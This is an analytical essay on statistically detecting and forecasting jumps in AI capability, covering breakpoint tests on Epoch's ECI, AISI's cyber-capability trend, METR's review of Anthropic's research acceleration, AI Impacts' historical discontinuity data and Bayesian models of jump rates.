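Predicting a jump means making a claim about models that do not exist yet, while detecting one means recognizing from the data that the pace has already changed. Detection can take a long time. Epoch AI dated a change in the pace of AI progress to April 2024 using scores up to December 2025, 20 months later. Waiting for that much evidence loses most of the warning, but a forecaster who reacts to every high score will often react to noise.

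### Fitting one breakpoint

The simplest tool is a line that may bend once:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − k)

Here t is the release date in years and k is the breakpoint. The score rises by b points a year before k and by b + c afterwards. For any given k, ordinary regression can estimate a, b and c.

Epoch took 149 models released since December 2021 and kept the 17 that had set a record on the ECI. It then tried 5,000 dates for k, excluding both ends of the period, where one segment would have very few readings. For each date it fitted the bent line and summed the squared errors. The sum was smallest for 8 April 2024, with a gain of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

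A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch had to check whether it fitted better by enough. Two standard scores, AIC and BIC, add a penalty for each parameter, and lower is better:

AIC = n × ln(E/n) + 2p

BIC = n × ln(E/n) + p × ln(n)

E is the total squared error, n the number of readings and p the number of parameters, which is 2 for the straight line and 4 for the bent one. Epoch's published scores imply that E was about 237 for the straight line and about 138 for the bent one. Bending the line lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are 5.7 times as likely if the trend bent. It also resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples.

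The redrawing also shows how uncertain the size and date of the change are. The 90% range is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two rates, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. For METR's time horizons, the same method put the break in October 2024, with a speed-up of only 40%.

The April date is odd, because the first reasoning models came out in September. The reason may be that Epoch's formula forces the two segments to meet. The slopes of the fitted lines differ by 7.1 points a year, so by 12 September 2024 the new line is about 3 points above the old one. If progress had continued at the old rate until September, then jumped 3 points and followed the faster trend, the two lines would still cross in April, although nothing happened then. Epoch's later comparison of eight curves did favour two separate lines with a step between them.

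### What the search costs

Suppose that Epoch had named 8 April 2024 before looking at the scores. The usual test statistic would be

F = (237 − 138) / (138 / 14) = 10.0

where 14 is the number of readings minus the three fitted parameters. Independent noise around a straight line would produce a value this high about 0.7% of the time.

Epoch chose the date of the trend change because it gave the best fit, but some date will fit best even if the trend never changed. With evenly spaced readings and independent noise, a test with a 5% false alarm rate at one fixed date has a rate of roughly 20% if the analyst can pick the best date from the middle 80% of the series. Correcting for this choice raises Epoch's 0.7% to about 4%. Trying 5,000 dates instead of 500 would raise the false alarm rate only slightly, because neighbouring dates give almost the same fit. AIC and BIC treat the date as one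 more ordinary parameter, which is probably too lenient.

The 4% is still fairly low, but it was calculated on the assumption that the errors are independent. If shocks accumulate, as in a random walk with drift, the series will wander away from any straight line and bends will appear by chance. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K points, the chance difference between the average yearly gains in two neighbouring periods of 2.3 and 1.6 years has a standard deviation of about 1.02 × K. The observed difference of 7.1 points is then 2.3 standard deviations if K is 3, but less than one if K is 8.

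The estimate of the rate before the break also depends on very few readings. Only six of the 17 records came before 8 April 2024, and four of those came between December 2021 and March 2022, when the best score rose from 104 to 119. Epoch's 90% interval for the earliest, DeepMind's Gopher, runs from 82 to 110. Epoch says that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not change its conclusions substantially, but doing so leaves even fewer readings to estimate the old rate.

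### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain when the real trend changed, so researchers cannot use real data to measure how often a detector is right. Ho and colleagues therefore tested theirs on simulated data in which they chose when the trend changed. In their main example, model capability and benchmark difficulty both rise steadily until 2027, and then capability starts to rise twice as fast. The example includes 600 models over ten years, each tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The detector estimates the models' capabilities from the benchmark scores alone, fits a line with one breakpoint to the frontier models, and raises an alarm if the later slope is more than a set multiple of the earlier one.

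Under moderate noise, the detector flagged a doubled rate within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. But on generated data with no acceleration, the detector still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

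A rough formula helps to carry these results over to real data. If the rate rises by Δ points a year, the gap between the new line and the old one after T years is Δ × T. With n readings a year, each with an error of standard deviation s, the extra slope reaches two standard errors after about

T = (12 × s² / (n × Δ²))^(1/3) years

According to this formula, eight times as much noise should make detection take 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long, close to the 4.1 in the simulation. A fourfold acceleration should also take about half as long to detect as a doubling. Ho and colleagues, however, were surprised to find that the size of the acceleration made little difference. This may be because the alarm sounds so often without any acceleration that it will also sound early by luck when there is one, whatever its size.

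Real series are harder. The example settings give 60 models a year, scattered around the trend by only about a month's worth of progress, whereas the ECI has had five or six records a year. Take five records a year, an error of 2 points and an old rate of 14 points a year:

| New rate, compared with the old | Time until the change reaches two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 10 months |
| 1.5 times | 7 months |
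| 2 times | 4.4 months |

These are best cases, because the formula assumes that the analyst knows the old rate and the date of the change. At five records a year, about two new records appear in 4.4 months.

Ho and colleagues also ran the detector on the real scores. It found a breakpoint in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast. This does not independently confirm Epoch's date, because Epoch used the same method on mostly the same models. When Ho and colleagues added data from before 2023, the speed-up fell to 1.7 times and the breakpoint moved to mid-2024.

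A ratio of 1.95 is just below the detector's threshold of 2, so the detector found no change. That result reflects the choice of threshold more than the progress of AI. If the rate exactly doubles, an unbiased estimate will still fall below 2 about half the time, however long the record. A lower threshold would catch more real changes but raise more false alarms.

### What an alarm is worth

How far an alarm should change a forecaster's mind depends on how likely the change was beforehand. Assume a 10% prior probability that the rate has recently doubled, and a detector that catches 90% of real doublings. With the average false alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

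P(change given alarm) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 0.09 / 0.432 = 21%

Out of 1,000 such situations, the rate has doubled in 100, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 342 of the 900 in which the rate has not changed, so most alarms are false.

| False alarm rate | Probability of a change after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
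| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

With these numbers, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm, because it cuts the probability of a change by more than four-fifths, while an alarm roughly doubles it. The false alarm rate would have to be 10% for an alarm to raise that probability to 50%.

A second alarm of the same quality would raise the 21% to 38%, but only if its errors were independent of the first alarm's. The ECI and METR's time horizons cover many of the same models, so alarms from both would raise it by less. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

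### The British cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of cybersecurity task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. It then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both performed well above both trends. In May, AISI wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

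AISI checked the February estimate of the doubling time by leaving out one model at a time. The result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounted for the estimate. But three months earlier the estimate had been 8 months, far outside that range. The check shows how much the estimate depends on each model already in the data, but it is a poor guide to how far new models will move it.

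The two surprising models were also the hardest to measure. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and it completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit on how much text the model could process and write. AISI could therefore tell that both models were above the trend but could not put a useful upper bound on how far above, which makes a new slope hard to estimate.

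METR's chart has the same weakness. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the previous months could be real or a statistical artefact.

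AISI was right to hold off on judging whether the trend had changed. Its advice that organisations strengthen their security now did not depend on the answer, because even the slower of its two doubling times means that cyber capability grows almost threefold in a year. AISI also found that a later version of Mythos Preview did better than the one it had tested before and was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A series with only one reading per model name would not show this gain.

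### How Anthropic tests itself

AI developers have more readings than outsiders because they can score unreleased models. Anthropic tracks how much faster its models now improve on the AECI, its own version of the ECI. The reported speed-up has risen each time. According to thezvi, the system card (the safety document that comes with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more in September 2026, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's November estimate of 1.9 included newer internal models.

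In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2, the number that matters most for its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

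If we treat METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability distribution for the true ratio, the chance that the ratio is above 2 is about 40%, so a yes-or-no answer is little better than a guess. Brinsa notes that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

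The estimate is even less certain than the interval suggests, because it depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If analysts chose October 2025 as the starting date after seeing the scores, that search also adds uncertainty that an ordinary confidence interval would leave out.

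Anthropic has also used evidence from its staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that a survey of how employees used its model supported the conclusion only weakly, because of the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. METR added that the argument overlooked a possible large acceleration before AI could do all the research itself. By the autumn, staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The factor for capability growth was only about 2, so self-rated productivity would be a poor alarm for changes in capability growth.

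Outsiders cannot settle the remaining questions for now. METR warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report with the company's own analysis in the coming weeks.

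A frontier made up of several companies' models can also accelerate without any company speeding up. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share rose.

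Capability records can behave the same way. If company A's best model scores 150 and gains 10 points a year, while company B's scores 140 and gains 20, B overtakes A after one year. The record then rises by 20 points a year instead of 10. A breakpoint test would correctly detect the speed-up, but anyone who had plotted the two companies separately could have predicted it. Fitting each company's models separately takes little work and should come before any search for a cause.

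### Forecasting after a break

Economists have long had to forecast just after something changed, without knowing what. David Hendry and Michael Clements studied why economic forecasts fail and found that the worst failures usually follow a shift in the level of a series. Their main remedy is to re-base the forecast by starting it from the latest value, as a random walk with drift does.

In the example below, a series has risen by 10 points a year and should reach 110 this year, but it reaches 120. The forecaster can keep the old line, start a new line from 120 at the old rate, or start from 120 and use this year's gain of 20 as the new rate. The table shows how far the actual values in the next three years are above (+) or below (−) each forecast.

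| What really happened | Old line | Re-based, old rate | Re-based, new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | +10, +10, +10 | 0, 0, 0 | −10, −20, −30 |
| Slope change | +20, +30, +40 | +10, +20, +30 | 0, 0, 0 |
| One noisy reading | 0, 0, 0 | −10, −10, −10 | −20, −30, −40 |

Re-basing eliminates the error from a level shift. After a slope change, it takes 10 points off each year's error, but the remaining error keeps growing. Re-basing again every year would stop that growth, but each one-year forecast would still be 10 points too low as long as the formula used the old rate. Adopting the new rate eliminates the error from a slope change but produces the largest errors if the high reading was noise. Re-basing (the middle column) is not the best choice for a slope change or a noisy reading, but it never has the largest errors in any row, so it is a sensible default when a forecaster cannot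 tell which pattern applies.

To correct the slope, the forecaster has to estimate a new one from the few readings since the break. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that it can pay to keep some data from before the break even when its date is known, since the old readings add bias but reduce variance. The same trade-off applies to averaging the old and new slopes. If the true slopes differ by Δ, the best weight on the new one is

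w = (Δ² + V_old) / (Δ² + V_old + V_new)

where V_old and V_new are the error variances of the two estimates. Suppose that a series gained 8 points a year over four years and 14 in the year since the break, and that its shocks accumulate. V_old is then K²/4 and V_new is K². Taking Δ as 6, the best weight on the new slope is 81% if K is 3 points, which gives a rate of 12.9 points a year. If K is 8, the weight is 45% and the rate 10.7. In practice the forecaster also has to estimate Δ from the same short record, and a breakpoint search tends to exaggerate it, because the search picks the date at which the two sides differ most clearly.

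After Claude Fable 5.2, forecasters have the same three choices: keep the old line, re-base it for a level shift, or assume a steeper slope. For November 2027, the old line gives 182 and the re-based line gives 188. The record was about 154 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the latest yearly gain is about 20 points, and carrying it forward gives 194. Epoch's changes to its scoring make that gain uncertain by a point or so. For May 2027, the three forecasts are 175, 181 and 184. With a typical error of 2 points, forecasters could probably use a record at that time to tell the old line from the other two. They could not reliably tell a level shift from a slope change, because those forecasts would be only 3 points apart.

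## How often other technologies jumped

AI's record is too short to show how often large jumps happen, but many other technologies have records going back decades or centuries. An event's base rate is its frequency in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, began a major search for a base rate of technological jumps with its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) and expanded it until 2020.

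The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to syphilis deaths. For each new data point, they measured how many years earlier the progress came than it would have at the old rate. They recorded every jump of 10 years or more and called those of 100 years or more "large". A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

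Data on book production in western Europe contain only one estimate every 50 or 100 years, so a point can easily be a century ahead of the best-fitting curve. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) did not count the jump after the invention of the printing press as a robust discontinuity, because it was not much larger than others in nearby centuries.

| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
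|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large robust jumps, since one event can move several trends.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
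| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
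| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Four of the ten concern speed across the Atlantic, so the list contains fewer independent cases than it seems to.

### What the jumps looked like

Before 1945, the power of the best explosives had doubled twice in roughly a thousand years, from about half that of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which added 11 more doublings at once. At the old rate, those would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years from the full dataset and more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

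The same bombs did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. In 2014 dollars, an additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the conventional bomb. AI Impacts suggested in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people have already tried hard to improve them.

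The 1919 transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aircraft had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already reach about 30 miles an hour, which the record liners averaged six years later, but it could not fly far. Gains in aircraft speed did not affect the Atlantic record for 16 years, until aircraft could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, and then the record reflected all of those gains at once.

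Neither of the two AI trends in the investigation, image recognition and chess, contained a jump of 10 years. In the annual ImageNet competition, every program mislabelled at least 25% of the images in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled only 16.4%, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. Grace puts this result only a few years ahead of a very short trend, although many people date the deep learning boom from it. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stands out.

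Progress often sped up after a jump. After ceramic superconductors were discovered, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace (2015) noted in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that by 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT. Explosive power had doubled ten times since 1945, or once every 18 months, whereas each earlier doubling had taken about 500 years.

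Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those such a change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Her inference matters for judging whether Claude Fable 5.2 was a level shift or the start of a steeper slope. However, the count shows only that changes of rate usually came with jumps. There were 88 jumps, and as few as 14 of them (16%) may have come with a change of rate.

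Sparse data also exaggerate the link. Suppose a technology gains 1 unit a year, then speeds up to 10 units a year, and the next measurement comes 15 years later. The measured gain is 150 units, which looks like a jump of 135 years at the old rate, even though only the rate changed abruptly. AI models appear every few weeks, so a change of rate is much less likely to look like a jump in a capability series.

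### How a different curve removes the jumps

The number of jumps found in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships depends on the curve chosen as the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) used a straight line up to 1804 and an exponential curve afterwards, and found eleven jumps of 10 years or more in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity. The largest was HMS *Warrior* in 1860, one of the navy's first two iron-hulled, armoured warships. At 6,039 tons, it was 47% larger than the previous year's record holder. The exponential trend rose by about half a percent a year, so *Warrior* was 77 years ahead of the trend.

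The data also fit a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a particular date:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

The constant c is negative, so 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869. On this curve, *Warrior* was nine years early, and none of the eleven jumps reaches 10 years. The civilian ship *Great Eastern*, at nearly 23,000 tons, was 11 years early instead of 416.

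Fitting a hyperbola removes the jumps, but this does not show that progress in ships was smooth. The curve predicts infinitely large ships in 1869, so the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, can't be more than 11 years early, whatever its size. The prediction also failed, since nobody built a longer ship for about 40 years.

Whether travel times around the world jumped also depends on the curve used for the trend. In *Discontinuous Progress*, the researcher Nuño Sempere found about four jumps when he extended past progress in a straight line. He thought a hyperbolic or exponential curve fitted more naturally, and on one such curve the first cosmonaut's flight was only a year off the trend. But that curve would eventually have predicted negative travel times.

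Anyone who applies these counts to AI must also choose a curve to measure jumps against. A superexponential forecast of METR's time horizons predicts enormous gains shortly before the date when it reaches infinity, so few gains in that period would count as jumps. A count of jumps is meaningful only if the curve would have given reasonable forecasts, which nobody can check until later measurements are available.

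### Cases chosen because they looked abrupt

AI Impacts (2019) chose its trends from about 90 suggestions of possible jumps, not at random. Some suggestions came from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, some from a public bounty, and others from searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. About 50 remained unexamined or unfinished. AI Impacts wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and where they tend to occur.

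Selection of this kind can greatly inflate a rate. If 50 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and people suggest 40% of the trends with jumps and 4% of those without, the list will have 20 trends with jumps and 38 without. A researcher who studies the whole list would find jumps in 34% of its trends, although the true share is 5%. The real investigation found large robust jumps in 32% of the trends it studied.

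This is why AI Impacts calls its frequencies a loose upper bound for similar technological trends. Some trends covered only part of a technology's history and may have missed jumps, which would make the frequencies too low, but probably by much less than the selection raises them.

Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Relying mostly on the Wikipedia article for each, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. These were aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, cars, transistors and PCR (a method of copying DNA).

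Sempere then guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large robust jumps, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%. He considered that test too strict, since it excludes printing. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had examined eight technologies on his list and found large robust jumps in three. Three in eight is close to Sempere's guess of a third, but with only eight cases the 95% interval for the share runs from 9% to 76%. Applying that interval to his 12 big jumps gives 1 to 9 technologies in 50.

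Other readers questioned the classification itself. The type of transistor that Sempere had in mind was at first slower and less reliable than the existing type, and computing power per dollar improved at almost the same rate before and after its invention. Petroleum use may have risen abruptly as it replaced another fuel, but people's ability to heat a home or travel may have improved gradually. These objections are convincing for transistors and petroleum, and suggest that 24% is too high for jumps in performance. They are less convincing for nuclear weapons, which also pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

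Knowing how often technologies jumped also reveals little about when a jump will come. Excluding printing, Sempere found that the technologies that jumped did so an average of 88 years after 1750 or after they began, whichever was later. From this he estimated that a technology that jumps at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year. For AI, he guessed a 30% chance of ever having a large robust jump and, if it does, a 2% chance each year, which comes to 0.6% a year. He said he had not derived these figures in any principled way.

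### Counting by records or by years

The AI Impacts data contain two rates that look equally suitable for AI. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large robust jumps, and each trend had 0.001 such jumps a year. Suppose that an AI series will have 30 new records in the next three years. The chance of at least one large robust jump is then

by records: 1 − (1 − 0.014)^30 = 35%

by years: 1 − (1 − 0.001)^3 = 0.3%

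Both calculations use the same historical data, but the first answer is more than 100 times the second. The two rates, 0.014 per data point and 0.001 per year, agree only for a series that gets a new data point about every 14 years. The AI series in the example gets one every five weeks. The ECI has fewer records, with 20 in three years and eight months, but the two rates still give 25% and 0.4% for a series of that length.

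Counting by records makes the estimate depend on how often companies release. If they delivered the same progress in 60 smaller steps instead of 30, the first estimate would rise to 57%, even though smaller steps should make a large jump less likely at any one release. Counting by years avoids this but gives a year of modern AI research the same chance of a jump as a year of eighteenth-century shipbuilding. The yearly rate is less misleading for a series with such frequent releases.

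The investigation also gives a third measure, the share of a trend's total progress that came from large robust jumps, which averaged 14%. Grace interprets this as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in such a jump. The measure suits questions about a particular capability because the forecaster doesn't need to know when it will arrive or how many releases will come first. However, the figure still comes from trends that AI Impacts chose for their jumps, and it covers only jumps equal to at least a century of progress.

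### A threshold too high for AI

Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate makes different technologies comparable, but it means that a technology that improves quickly needs a very large gain to count as a jump. At 14 ECI points a year, the smallest jump that AI Impacts would record, 10 years of progress, is 140 points. That is more than three times the gain of about 43 points from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra over the past three and a half years. A large jump, 100 years of progress, would be 1,400 points.

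Extrapolating time horizons gives an even stranger result. If they double every 3.6 months, they double 33 times in ten years. A horizon of one 40-hour work week would then grow to tasks that take one person more than 100 million working years. Even at METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow to almost 3,000 working years.

When a trend is slow, even a tiny improvement can count as a jump. The tallest structures took 7,000 years to go from 5 to 13 metres, or about a millimetre a year. At that rate, a pyramid 12 centimetres taller than the previous record would have been a century ahead of the trend.

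The null results for AI are therefore little reassurance. A jump of three years, roughly the size of AlexNet's, would be 42 ECI points today, nearly the whole gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. A jump of four years, like the one in chess, would be 56 points. Either would shock anyone who plans around AI, but AI Impacts would not record it.

One remedy could be to scale the bar to the length of the record. The 10-year bar is about 4% of the 239 years of warship data, and 4% of the ECI's 44 months is less than two months. Fable 5.2 came about five months early, which on this scale matches a 27-year jump in warship size. Five of the eleven tonnage jumps were at least that large. This scaling is also arbitrary, since the same jump would become a smaller share of the record as the record grew. Fable 5.2 can therefore look either trivial or fairly large beside historical cases, depending on the convention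 used.

Counting jumps equal to six months or a year of progress in fast-moving technologies of the past would give a better base rate. This would need several data points a year, which few of the older records have.

### Google DeepMind's argument for continuity

The safety plans of at least one leading company depend on large jumps being rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. If so, the company can test its safeguards on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, rather than for a system of any strength at any moment.

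The assumption allows some surprises, as long as they are not too large, frequent or general. It also does not limit how much progress can happen in a year. If AI took over much of AI research, capability could jump within months and the assumption would still hold, because research effort would have jumped too. Shah and colleagues support the assumption with four claims.

The first claim is that large jumps are rare in fields where many people work hard to improve the same thing, because progress then comes from many smaller lines of work. When these depend on one another, the gain from a breakthrough in one is soon limited by slow progress in another. If they can replace one another, unexpectedly fast progress in some partly offsets unexpectedly slow progress in others. For example, if 25 independent lines of work each typically differ from expectations by five months' progress, their average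 typically differs by one month.

AI Impacts' data give this some support. The 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Shah and colleagues also cite the investigation as evidence that jumps are rare, but it supports that claim less well. Its sample cannot show how common jumps are, and Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". The historical count is also per year, while the claim is about inputs. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so the jump in explosives partly reflects a jump in spending.

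Results since 2025 show a weakness in the averaging argument. Reasoning training raised scores in programming and mathematics at about the same time, so the streams were not independent. If surprises in the 25 streams had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the typical surprise in their average would be 3.6 months instead of one.

The second claim is that broad measures of capability have not jumped. Shah and colleagues cite a study that predicted overall scores on large collections of tests to within 20 percentage points when training compute grew tenfold. Another study predicted the average score on 17 tasks to within 1 point, using a twentieth of the predicted model's compute.

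The ECI has since been fairly smooth over time, and even Fable 5.2 was only a few months ahead of Epoch's trend. However, the slope has changed. Companies also rarely publish the inputs behind a model, so outsiders cannot tell how far each model was above a trend in compute and research effort. If METR is right that the use of AI in research caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, this counts as a rise in an input under DeepMind's definition, and so is not evidence against continuity. Without a separate measure of research effort, almost any acceleration can be explained this way, so the assumption of continuity is hard to refute.

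The third claim is that even single tasks almost never go from chance to above 90% in one step of scaling. Shah and colleagues found only a few exceptions, including GPT-3's leap on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4's on a test designed to trip up language models. Both steps increased training compute roughly tenfold. On most tasks with reported leaps, the gain was below 50 points.

ARC-AGI-3 has since come closer to the limit without breaking it. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra beat the previous record, which was already well above zero, by about 33 points. People still had little time to react, because the best score had been close to zero six months earlier.

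Better tools are the clearest challenge to this claim, since in the Naptime test they multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's success rate without any retraining. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider could discover a technique that suddenly strengthens models already in public use.

Lastly, they claim that no specific mechanism for future jumps is likely. They find threshold effects the most plausible candidate, but expect them to matter little because other fields also have thresholds and jumps there are rare. Their AI example is prompting a model to reason step by step, which only helps models above a certain size. The best available score still rises smoothly, because the threshold is the size at which step-by-step prompting overtakes ordinary prompting.

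That example depends on the new method being able to compete from the start. Suppose an old method is at 100 points and gains 2 a year, while a new one is at 60 and gains 10. The new method catches up after five years, at 110, and the record then rises faster but doesn't jump. If something keeps the new method out of use until year nine, it enters at 150 when the old method is at 118. That 32-point jump equals 16 years of progress at the old rate.

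Aircraft and missiles both crossed the Atlantic in the second way. Two of AI Impacts' ten events therefore came from the kind of threshold that Shah and colleagues expect to have little effect. Grace points out that someone who had plotted rocket speeds alongside aircraft speeds could have predicted the missile jump. Epoch compared curves and found both a step and a steeper slope when reasoning models arrived. That would fit either a method that entered late and already ahead or a sudden increase in spending on that method, and the public scores aren't enough to tell which happened.

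## Modelling jumps as rare events of uncertain size

A forecaster can treat the 2024 step, whatever its cause, as one event in a random process and ask how soon the next will come and how large it will be. Such a model combines a rate (the average number of jumps a year) with a distribution of jump sizes. It helps to treat these separately because they need different data and can be wrong in different ways.

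### One jump in seven years

The usual model for the timing of rare events is the Poisson process. It assumes that jumps happen at a constant average rate of λ a year and that one jump doesn't change the chance of another. The chance of no jump in the next t years is then e^(−λt). At a known rate of one jump every seven years, the chance of at least one within two years is 1 − e^(−2/7), or about 25%.

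Nobody knows the rate of jumps in AI capability. Many people date the era of large-scale training from 2019, which gives a record of about seven years. Suppose it contains one jump, the step that came with reasoning models. If jumps occur at a rate of λ per year, the probability of exactly one in seven years is 7λ × e^(−7λ). This probability is highest at a rate of one jump every seven years, and falls to half its peak at one every 30 years and one every 2.6 years. A single event therefore leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of more than ten.

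The Bayesian remedy is to start with a distribution over possible rates and update it. A gamma distribution is convenient because the update is just addition. It has two settings, which work like v imaginary jumps in b imaginary years. After S real jumps in T real years, the settings become v + S and b + T, and the chance of no jump in the next t years is

(1 + t / (b + T))^−(v + S)

If a prior adds v imaginary jumps and no imaginary years to a record of one real jump in seven years, the chance of another jump within two years is 1 − (7/9)^(v + 1). Three standard priors differ only in v.

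| Prior | v | a | Chance of another jump within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant | 0 | 1 | 22% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Flat (every rate equally likely) | 1 | 2 | 40% |

The scale-invariant prior comes from requiring that the forecast not depend on whether the rate is measured per month or per year, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. The flat prior is closest to Laplace's rule of succession. After S successes in T trials, that rule gives the next trial a (S + 1) / (T + 2) chance of success, as if there had already been one extra success and one extra failure.

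Laplace's rule needs separate trials, but time is continuous, so the forecast depends on how time is divided. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade is one trial, the rule gives a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. If it is ten yearly trials, the chance is 52%, and as the trials get shorter it approaches 50%. Their continuous version of the rule removes this dependence. For a period fixed in advance, they recommend a = S + 1, which gives 40% in the AI example.

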